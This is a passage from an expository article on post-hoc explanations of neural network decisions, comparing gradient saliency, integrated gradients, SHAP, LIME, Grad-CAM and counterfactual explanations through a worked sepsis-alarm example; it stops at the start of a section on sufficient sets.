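# Post-hoc explanations of neural network decisions and the limits of decision-point logs

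## What a decision-point log is

A neural network is a computer program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, and even the people who built it often cannot tell why it gave one output rather than another. Post-hoc explanation is an attempt to explain the output afterwards, using a second procedure that examines the network and reports which inputs, steps or thresholds mattered most. Doctors, regulators and the people affected by the network's decisions have an interest in these records because they appear to give the reasons for a decision, though researchers disagree about how far they do.

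In an emergency department, a model might keep recalculating each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response to infection. When an alarm goes off, a panel beside it might read "high lactate, low blood pressure". The panel is a hypothetical example in a real setting. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system built around a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. The system can also identify which measurements raised or lowered a patient's risk score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on COMPOSER's use in two emergency departments in San Diego, where it sent nurses about 235 alerts a month. The nurse had to judge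 whether to call a doctor, and knowing the reasons for an alert would help with that decision.

The five words on the panel could mean several different things. They could mean only that the model received a high lactate value and a low pressure reading. They could mean that no alarm would have sounded if one of the two values had been normal, or if both had. They could mean that these two values were enough for an alarm, whatever else was in the chart. They could also mean that some scoring method gave lactate and pressure the largest numbers. A hurried reader may even think they describe the patient's illness rather than the model. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the same wording fits them all.

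### The model, its score and its opacity

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers (here the patient's measurements), passes them through layers of simple units and returns one or more numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) writes one layer as xᵢ = σ(W xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, W is the table of weights and σ is the activation function. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a large number of past cases. COMPOSER's developers used the records of 515,720 patients to train and validate their network.

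When a network is used to trigger an alarm, it outputs a score, and a step outside the network compares that score with a threshold that people choose. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of patients with suspected sepsis, took COMPOSER's score, which runs from 0 to 11, and divided patients at 6 into "sepsis possible" and "sepsis probable". Two patients with nearly the same score can therefore get different labels if their scores fall on either side of 6. Explaining why an alarm sounded requires explaining both why the score was so high, which concerns the network, and why a score that high counts as alarming, which does not.

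People usually call a model a "black box" when they cannot follow its workings. The name is slightly misleading, because a developer can inspect every weight and still not understand how the model works. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, calls an algorithm opaque when humans find it difficult or impossible to understand the internal logic behind its individual predictions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on the observer, so a model may be clear to its developers and opaque to a cardiologist, or the reverse.

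*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "white-box" models, such as decision trees and linear regression, whose explanation is built in, from black-box models, which people explain by applying post-hoc methods after training. It also separates local explanations, which concern the output for a single case, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across many cases. The sepsis panel gives a post-hoc, local explanation.

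One advantage of a decision-point log over explanations of image models is that its terms have clear meanings. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel means nothing by itself. When a method highlights an area of a scan and a doctor recognises a kidney there, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. A clinician who reads "lactate" on a panel at least knows which measurement it refers to, and can ask whether it should matter for this patient.

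### Fixing the vocabulary

The field's other terms are less settled. Afroogh and colleagues complain that some authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably while others distinguish them, and they put "explanation" in quotation marks whenever they mean what the field's methods produce. "Decision-point log" and "pseudo-explanation" have no agreed technical definitions at all. The meanings below are therefore stipulations.

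A *decision-point log* records, for one output, the inputs, steps or thresholds that a person or system reports as having mattered most. A *pseudo-explanation* is a statement that has the form of an explanation but does not answer the why-question it is offered to answer. The second term is a criticism, and applying it fairly requires first stating the question. Watson gives the question a general form: why did the model predict this outcome, and not some alternative, for this input? In his example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease that neither he nor his doctor would have suspected. When they ask the software company why, it replies that they should accept the diagnosis because the model is very accurate. Even if the model is accurate, the company could give the same reply to any other patient about any other diagnosis, so the reply does not explain why Jack got this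 one.

*Faithfulness* is the extent to which an explanation is true of the model's own behaviour, and *plausibility* is the extent to which it seems reasonable to a human reader. Shashikumar and colleagues found that temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate were among the variables that contributed most to rising risk scores. All three have a known relation to sepsis, which is good evidence that the explanation is plausible. It is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because someone could have compiled much the same list from a sepsis textbook without examining the model.

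### Records of the run and records made afterwards

A decision-point log is either an execution record or a reconstructed record. An *execution record* is written by the system as it runs and lists the inputs it received, the model version, the steps it took, and the output. A list of the tools an AI agent called is also an execution record. A *reconstructed record* is a list of factors that a separate procedure works out by probing or approximating the model.

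An execution record can capture several decisions in COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis. Before making a prediction, the system compares the patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic cases. If the data resemble neither closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. This happened in roughly 20 per cent of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8 per cent for patients with it. Otherwise, the system compares its score with a threshold. In their evaluation, Shashikumar and colleagues also silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. The system actually branches at each of these points, and software can record which branch it took. If a nurse asks why no alarm sounded at three o'clock for a patient who was plainly getting worse, there may be a complete and literal answer, such as that the score was above the threshold but an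 alarm had already sounded at noon.

"High lactate, low blood pressure" is a different kind of entry. The execution record contains the lactate value along with every other input, but running the network does not identify which two inputs mattered most. Another procedure selected them, so the panel is a reconstructed record, even if it appears in the same second as the alarm and carries the same time stamp. It may still be accurate, but it can be wrong about the model in a way that a correctly written execution record cannot.

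### Where a network branches

For a decision tree, the two kinds of record are the same. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) defines a decision tree as starting in exactly one node and ending in decisions. A simple tree for sepsis might test for fever and then, if there is fever, test the heart rate. The log "fever: yes; heart rate above 100: yes; alarm" records every step the program took.

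Many neural networks have branch points of this kind, but only in a limited sense. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and passes the sum on unchanged if it is positive; in symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. This is the only branching in a plain ReLU network, because everything else is multiplication and addition. The whole network therefore reduces to a single linear formula for all inputs that switch on the same units. Monke and colleagues call the list of on and off states the activation pattern.

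A ReLU network is therefore, in a strict sense, a decision tree. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, builds the tree by turning each unit into a yes/no test and putting a linear formula at the end of each path. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) states as a theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that behaves exactly as it does. In small cases the tree can be easy to read. Aytekin trained a tiny network, with a variant of ReLU, to approximate y = x². Its tree had 16 end points, but many of the tests were redundant (if x is already known to be below −1.16, it must also be below 0.32), and removing them left only five end points. For x = 2, the complete log is that x is above 1, so the output is 3.47x − 2.83, or 4.11. A reader can see how the network got its answer and that it is slightly above the true value of 4.

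The tests in Aytekin's example are easy to read only because the input is a single number, so each test can be written as a cut-off on x. With many inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of potentially all of them with zero. A node in the tree for a sepsis network might test whether 0.3 times lactate, minus 0.8 times blood pressure, plus forty other terms, is greater than zero, rather than whether lactate is high.

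Although every entry in a decision-point log is true, the log can be too long for anyone to read. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points. Aytekin notes that 64 filters in a first layer already give at least 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. The log for one input is much shorter than the tree because it follows a single path and needs only one entry per unit. But an image classifier can still produce a very long log, because each filter applies the same weights at every position of the picture, and each position has its own on/off state. If 64 filters cover each point of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer alone yields some 3.2 million entries.

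Monke and colleagues reduce the storage needed by building only the branches that the training data reach, and their trees match the networks' outputs to machine precision. Extrapolating from small data sets, they estimate that a network of 10,000 hidden units would take 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, where an older method would have needed more than 10^23. But they concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, and they condense them into importance scores for the inputs. Smooth activation functions bend gradually and have no corner at which to switch. For networks that use them, the exact tree becomes infinitely wide, as Aytekin admits, so there is no finite set of branches to log.

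An exact tree is as faithful to a network as a second model can be, but for a sizeable network it is about as hard to understand as the weights. This counts against the argument by Afroogh and colleagues that a black box with a completely faithful second model would simply be an interpretable model. It also means that to make a list short enough for a panel, someone has to decide what "mattering" means and how much to leave out, because the network does not determine either.

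### The two-sign alarm

A network small enough to log completely shows the same difficulty without the bulk. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use one with two inputs and a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) to show where certain scoring methods go wrong. It is easy to give it a hospital reading. Let A be 1 if lactate is high and 0 if it is not, and let B be 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 if it is not. The output is

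f(A, B) = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

and the alarm sounds when f is above 0.5. The hidden unit is the part max(0, 1 − A − B). With B fixed at 0, what remains is the one-variable function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes a similar point. There are only four possible patients.

| High lactate (A) | Low blood pressure (B) | 1 − A − B | Hidden unit | Output f | Alarm |
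|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | on | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | off | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | off | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | off | 1 | yes |

The alarm sounds if either sign is present, and having both doesn't change the output. For the patient with both signs, the hidden unit's sum is −1, so the unit is off. No other unit could switch, so the complete log of the network's branching is the word "off". The log is perfectly faithful, but a clinician learns nothing from it. It would be the same for a patient with high lactate alone or low blood pressure alone. Someone who knows the formula can infer from "off" that 1 − A − B is not above zero, and so that at least one sign was present, which is the alarm's rule. But that reader already has the rule from the weights, and the log adds only whether the patient met it.

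A programmer could get the same four outputs from a tree that checks lactate first and checks blood pressure only if lactate is normal. For the patient with both signs, that tree's log would read "lactate high: alarm". It would correctly omit blood pressure, because the program never checked it. The network combines both signs in one sum at the same time, so whether the panel prints one or both depends on a rule that someone added outside the network.

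## How methods score the inputs behind an output

A panel usually scores every input and prints the inputs with the largest scores. A set of such scores, one per input feature, is an *attribution*. The network gives only one output, but the analyst wants scores for perhaps forty inputs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many sets of scores are compatible with one output. Each method therefore has to add its own condition about what it means for an input to matter. The two-sign alarm is small enough to work through most of these conditions by hand. The patient below has both signs, so A = B = 1 and f = 1.

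### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to score the pixels of photographs. Their starting point was a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear formula approximates it, and the weights of that formula are the derivatives

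wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x₀.

A pixel's score is the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. These scores form a saliency map, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot, but the map does not show whether the class score would rise or fall, because the absolute value drops the sign.

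For the patient with both signs, lowering A to 0.99 raises the hidden unit's sum only from −1 to −0.99, so the unit stays off and f stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and a panel that printed only non-zero scores would be blank while the alarm was sounding. The zeros are correct as gradients, since a small change in either sign would not change f, but they are a poor explanation of why this patient set off the alarm and a healthy one did not.

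*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines a formal requirement called sensitivity. If two inputs differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients fail this requirement when the function changes between the two inputs but is flat at the one being explained, because the gradient there is zero.

### Integrated gradients

The same paper's remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a reference input to the actual one. The reference is the *baseline*, which stands for the features being absent. For the alarm it is (0, 0), a patient with neither sign. With x′ for the baseline, the integrated gradient of feature i is

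IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The variable α gives the position on a straight line from the baseline input (α = 0) to the patient's input (α = 1). The integral averages the gradient along that line.

On the alarm's line, both signs, A and B, equal α, so the hidden unit's sum is 1 − 2α. While α is below 0.5, the unit is on, f equals A + B, and the gradient for A is 1. Above 0.5, the unit is off and the gradient is 0. The gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the line, and multiplying it by the change in A, 1 − 0, gives A a score of 0.5. The calculation for B is identical.

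The two scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for practically any network and lets developers check their arithmetic. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. *Axiomatic Attribution* recommends 20 to 300 steps, and more if the scores' total doesn't match the difference in outputs. With 20 steps, the alarm's scores are 0.45 each (counting the gradient at the corner as 0), so they add up to 0.9 and the developer can see that the total is too low. With 300 steps, each score is 0.497.

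Most points on the line do not represent possible patients, because a high-lactate flag is either 0 or 1, yet the network's behaviour at those points affects the score. Another model, A + B(1 − A)², gives the same output as the alarm for all four possible patients. Its integrated gradients for the patient with both signs are 2/3 for lactate and 1/3 for blood pressure. A hospital could not distinguish the two models by their alarms, but their panels would rank the signs differently.

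The scores can still expose real faults. *Axiomatic Attribution* describes a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours, which is chemically odd. The network's architecture caused this by making atoms of the same type, with the same number of each kind of bond, contribute identically.

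### Removing one feature at a time

Perhaps the most natural way to find out whether something mattered is to take it away. The score is then the drop in output,

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value).

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested which parts of a photograph affected a network's output by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. If it covered the face but left a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel disrupted the classification more than covering the lettering did. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the output depends on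 it.

For the alarm, removing lactate gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and removing blood pressure gives f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0. Removing both gives 1 − 0 = 1. Either sign alone is enough to trigger the alarm, so removing only one has no effect. Both zeros are correct, but a clinician would be wrong to conclude from them that neither sign matters.

This simple test is one of many removal methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 methods as ways of simulating the removal of features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results, for example with Shapley values.

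### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the players and the output is what they have won. The method starts with every feature absent, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output rises at each step. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. In symbols,

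φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The alarm has only two orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 | f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0 |
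| Blood pressure first | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Part of its appeal is a theorem that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it as much or more.

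Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness theorem, based on different conditions from those for Shapley values, and the two methods can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution* gives the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the variables can be raised. The minimum rises only when the second variable is raised, so each variable gets 0.5. The paper calls a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because a uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies the chosen conditions and doesn't justify the conditions themselves.

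Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. In one experiment, 30 participants learned a sickness score that was 5 for a person with only fever or only cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. They then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Across this and a second task, Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with rival methods. But the instructions told people to divide up the total, which is what Shapley values do. Fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and cough's is the same. Without the fever, the score would have been 5, which might surprise anyone who read the value of 1 as "fever raised the score by 1".

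The exact calculation evaluates 2ⁿ sets for n features. For 40 clinical measurements, that is about a trillion sets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model around a single case and presents the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. The procedure first describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, each either present (1) or absent (0). It then switches off random selections of those parts, runs the original model on each variant, and fits a linear formula g to the results by minimising

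Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is a variant in the model's input format, and z′ is the same variant as a list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the variant's distance D from the original case grows, and σ sets how quickly. The function Ω penalises complex formulas; Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of terms.

The alarm has only four variants, so sampling is unnecessary. If all four have equal weight, the average output is 1 when lactate is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so the slope for lactate is 0.5. By symmetry, the slope for blood pressure is also 0.5. The average output over all four variants is 0.75, and the two slopes contribute an average of 0.25 each, so the intercept is 0.25.

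| A | B | Alarm's output | 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

For this patient, the formula predicts 1.25, a value the alarm cannot produce. No straight-line formula can reproduce a rule in which a second sign adds nothing once the first is present.

Equal weights are a simplification, because LIME gives more weight to variants close to the case. If removing a sign cuts a variant's weight to a tenth (σ is then about 0.66, with straight-line distance), both slopes fall to 0.09 and the linear fit's prediction for this patient improves to 1.008. As σ shrinks further, the slopes approach 0, which is the score that single-feature removal gives. An analyst can therefore get any score between 0 and 0.5 for lactate by changing σ and leaving the model as it is, and the scores get smaller as the fit near the patient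 improves.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model. They thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting the explanations.

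LIME has also revealed a flaw in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that for one post it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues then counted the words in the training data and found "Posting" in 22 per cent of the examples, with 99 per cent of those examples in the atheism class. Because the count is independent of LIME, this is better evidence than an explanation that merely looks sensible.

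Lundberg and Lee showed that a fit of the same kind yields Shapley values if the analyst drops the complexity penalty and chooses the right weights. For M features, a variant with k of them present gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. This is Kernel SHAP. With two features, each one-sign variant has weight 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5, while the variants with both signs and with neither have infinite weight. The formula must then match the alarm exactly at 0 and at 1, which gives 0.5A + 0.5B. It is right about the patient and wrong about anyone with a single sign, for whom it predicts 0.5 instead of 1. LIME with equal weights also scored each sign 0.5, but it spread its errors over all four patients.

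### Grad-CAM

LIME copes with images by grouping pixels into patches. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper *Grad-CAM*, uses the grid that already exists inside an image network. The last convolutional layer contains many channels, each a coarse map of where one filter responded to the picture. Grad-CAM gives each channel k a weight, the gradient of the class score y averaged over all Z cells of the channel's map Mₖ:

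αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Mₖ(i, j).

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Mₖ(i, j)).

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they respond with 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears bright on the heatmap. A cell where they respond with 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to 0. The heatmap therefore doesn't show evidence against the class, so a dark area may be irrelevant or may have counted against the label.

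The Grad-CAM map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The map still separates objects well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlighted only the cat, while guided backpropagation, a finer-grained method related to the gradient map, gave almost the same picture for both animals. But Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a heatmap over the cat doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they combined the two methods to show the stripes.

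They also tested whether the maps locate objects. A box around the brightest region, together with the network's top label, was wrong for 56.5 per cent of test images, against 61.1 per cent for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. But a network can recognise an object partly by its surroundings, and an accurate map of such a network would highlight the background and score worse on this test.

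### What the baseline stands for

Integrated gradients, removal, LIME and Shapley values all compare the input with a version that has something missing, so someone has to choose how to represent its absence. *Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output close to zero, such as a black image. The integrated gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline at each pixel. With a black baseline, any black pixel therefore scores exactly 0, even if the network recognised a black cat by its dark fur.

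For clinical measurements, "absent" might mean a normal value or the average over the hospital's patients. It can't mean zero, because a blood pressure of zero would mean the patient is dead. The alarm avoids this problem because its inputs are already coded as signs, but its scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a patient with only high lactate, (1, 0), the output is the same for the baseline and the patient, so both signs get Shapley values of 0. If the baseline is instead the average patient, and half of all patients have each sign, independently of the other, the average output is 0.75. Learning that one sign is present raises the expected output to 1, and learning that the other is present adds nothing. Each sign therefore gets (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125, a quarter of its earlier score. The model and the patient are the same in all three calculations, but the baseline determines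 whether the panel explains why this patient differs from a healthy one, from one with high lactate, or from the typical one.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) raise a related objection in *Neural Network Attributions*. For the function *y* = *ab* with baseline (2, 2), integrated gradients assign about 3.5 points to *a* at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although *a* is 3 both times. They call this misleading. The numbers are defensible, though, because raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the product if *b* is still 2 and 100 if *b* is already 100, and 51 is the average of the two. The objection holds for readers who expect a feature's score to depend on that feature alone. For them, Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose averaging over the other inputs, but the resulting scores no longer have to add up to the output.

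### When features move together

Because clinical measurements are correlated, a program that averages over absent features must choose which patients' values to fill in. If lactate is known and blood pressure is removed, the program can draw blood pressures from all patients, which breaks the correlation between the two, or only from patients with similar lactate, which keeps it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that outputs feature A. A second feature, C, always equals A in the data, but the model ignores it. A is 1 in half of all cases, and both features are 1 in the case being explained.

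| Features known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If a method breaks the correlation between A and C, adding A always contributes 0.5 and adding C contributes nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. If the method keeps the correlation, C provides the same information as A. Whichever feature is added first then contributes 0.5 and the other contributes 0, so each gets an average of 0.25. C gets half the credit even though the model's code never uses it.

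Janzing and colleagues conclude that breaking the correlation between inputs is right. They treat the computation as a causal system in which the numbers entered into the program cause its output. Changing the lactate value entered does not change the pressure value entered, however closely the two are correlated in real patients. This conclusion contradicts Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, which keeps the correlation. By the same argument, Kernel SHAP is right to break the correlation, although it does so as a computational shortcut.

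In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice of whether to break correlations between inputs a catch-22. Breaking them means running the model on impossible cases. Their example is a feature that is the product of two others, and a clinical equivalent is the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. A program that breaks correlations may give the model a heart rate of 120, a pressure of 80 and a shock index of 0.5, although the index must be 1.5. Training never prepared the model for such a patient, but the score still includes its output for that case.

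Keeping correlations avoids impossible patients but requires modelling how every group of features depends on every other. It also makes the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example above, A scores 0.5 if it is the only feature listed, 0.25 if C is listed too, and 0.17 if there is a third copy. This matters in practice because hospital records are full of near-copies.

Kumar and colleagues note that giving credit to C can still help an auditor detect a proxy, as when a lender's model never receives an applicant's race but uses an address that reveals it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using knowledge of what causes what in the world to decide whether C gets credit. C gets its 0.25 if it causes A, because setting C then changes A and so the output, but it gets nothing if A causes C. That may be the right approach for an auditor who wants to know how a person's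 circumstances led to a decision. A decision-point log concerns the model's own use of its inputs, so breaking the correlation suits it better, as long as the reader knows that imaginary patients were used to produce the numbers.

### What each score means

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, name SHAP and LIME as the two most common methods for tabular data, such as the data in a patient's chart. For neural networks, the 2024 review by Wang and colleagues covers gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Both publications predate 2025, so they are only indirect evidence of what hospitals and companies use in 2025 and 2026. Salih and colleagues also doubt that users know how the scores are produced, and the same score of 0.5 can mean quite different things.

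| Method | Scores for the two signs | Literal meaning of a feature's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 and 0 | The output would change at this rate, up or down, if this feature alone changed very slightly. |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | This feature accounts for this much of the change in output as all features move in a straight line from the baseline to the case. |
| Single-feature removal | 0 and 0 | The output would fall by this much if this feature alone went to its baseline value. |
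| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | The presence of this feature adds this much in the linear formula that best fits the model's outputs on variants of the case. |
| Shapley values and SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | Adding this feature raises the output by this much on average over all orders, given a chosen way of filling in absent features. |
| Grad-CAM | not applicable | The channels active in this part of the image add up to this much, after weighting each by the average response of the class score to it and setting negative totals to zero. |

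## What would have changed the output, and what was enough to produce it

Instead of scores, a panel could display a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have had to be different for the alarm not to go off, or a *sufficient set*, which lists the values that were enough to set it off. Both sound more like ordinary reasons than a score of 0.5 does, and anyone with access to the model can test them by running it on altered inputs.

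### The nearest input with a different output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model. The EU's highest court has since accepted that such "what if" information may be enough.

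Countless other changes to the application would also have led to approval, so the method looks for the smallest one. With x for the original input, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance, it solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises an input x′ whose output differs from the target y′, the second penalises distance from the original input, and λ sets how heavily the first penalty counts relative to the second. Software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The procedure resembles training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

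For the two-sign alarm and the patient with both signs, the target is 0.5, the highest output at which the alarm stays silent, and the distance is the sum of the changes in A and B. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.25 at (1, 1) and 1.5 at a point where A + B = 0.5, so the best x′ is the patient's own input. If λ is 100, the loss at (1, 1) rises to 25 while the other stays at 1.5, so moving is better. Even then, an optimiser that followed gradients from the patient's own values would never move, because the output is flat there. Wachter and colleagues start each run from random values because a search of this kind can get stuck.

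The search then produces a tie. The points (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) are all 1.5 away, and so is (−0.5, 1), which leaves blood pressure low and gives lactate a value that no patient can have. If the distance adds up squared changes instead, (0.25, 0.25) is the single closest point. But a sign is either present or absent, so none of these points describes a patient. When the search is limited to possible patients, the only answer is to remove both signs.

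### Distance, feasibility and rival answers

The same difficulties appeared when Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for two white students under three distance measures, with race restricted to its two permitted codes.

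| Distance | Student with grades 3.7, test 48.0 | Student with grades 2.7, test 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | grades −1.6, test 45.9 | grades 8.4, test 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | grades 3.5, test 33.1 | grades 2.9, test 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median deviation | grades 3.7, test 32.4 | grades 2.7, test 34.9 |

Grade averages vary by a point or two and test scores by tens of points. An unscaled distance treats a point of either as equally large, so it prefers to change the grades, and it ends up with values that no student could have. The last row uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend,

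d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is feature k's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Adding up absolute changes tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes for a short sentence: "If your test score had been 34.9, your predicted grade would have been average." For yes/no signs the formula needs a patch, because the median deviation is 0 whenever more than half of the patients share the same value.

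The data code race as 0 or 1, but the first search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so Wachter and colleagues fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the solution closer to the student's original data. In the final results, the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample changed their race to white and raised their test scores, which is evidence that the predictions for them depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed race, although the network was the same. A counterfactual includes only some of the things an output depends on, so an auditor can't conclude that a model ignores race just because a counterfactual leaves race unchanged.

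Feasibility is harder to enforce for images. A barely visible change to many pixels can flip a network's label, and the changed image counts as a near counterfactual even though it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues think researchers need a better account of what real images look like before counterfactuals can work reliably for images.

They also doubt that the nearest change is always the most useful, since it may involve something the applicant cannot alter, while a slightly larger change would involve something they can. They propose offering several counterfactuals, which the random starts already produce. Someone still has to decide how many to show and which ones, and a lender has a motive to leave out an embarrassing one.

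### Finding a set that is enough

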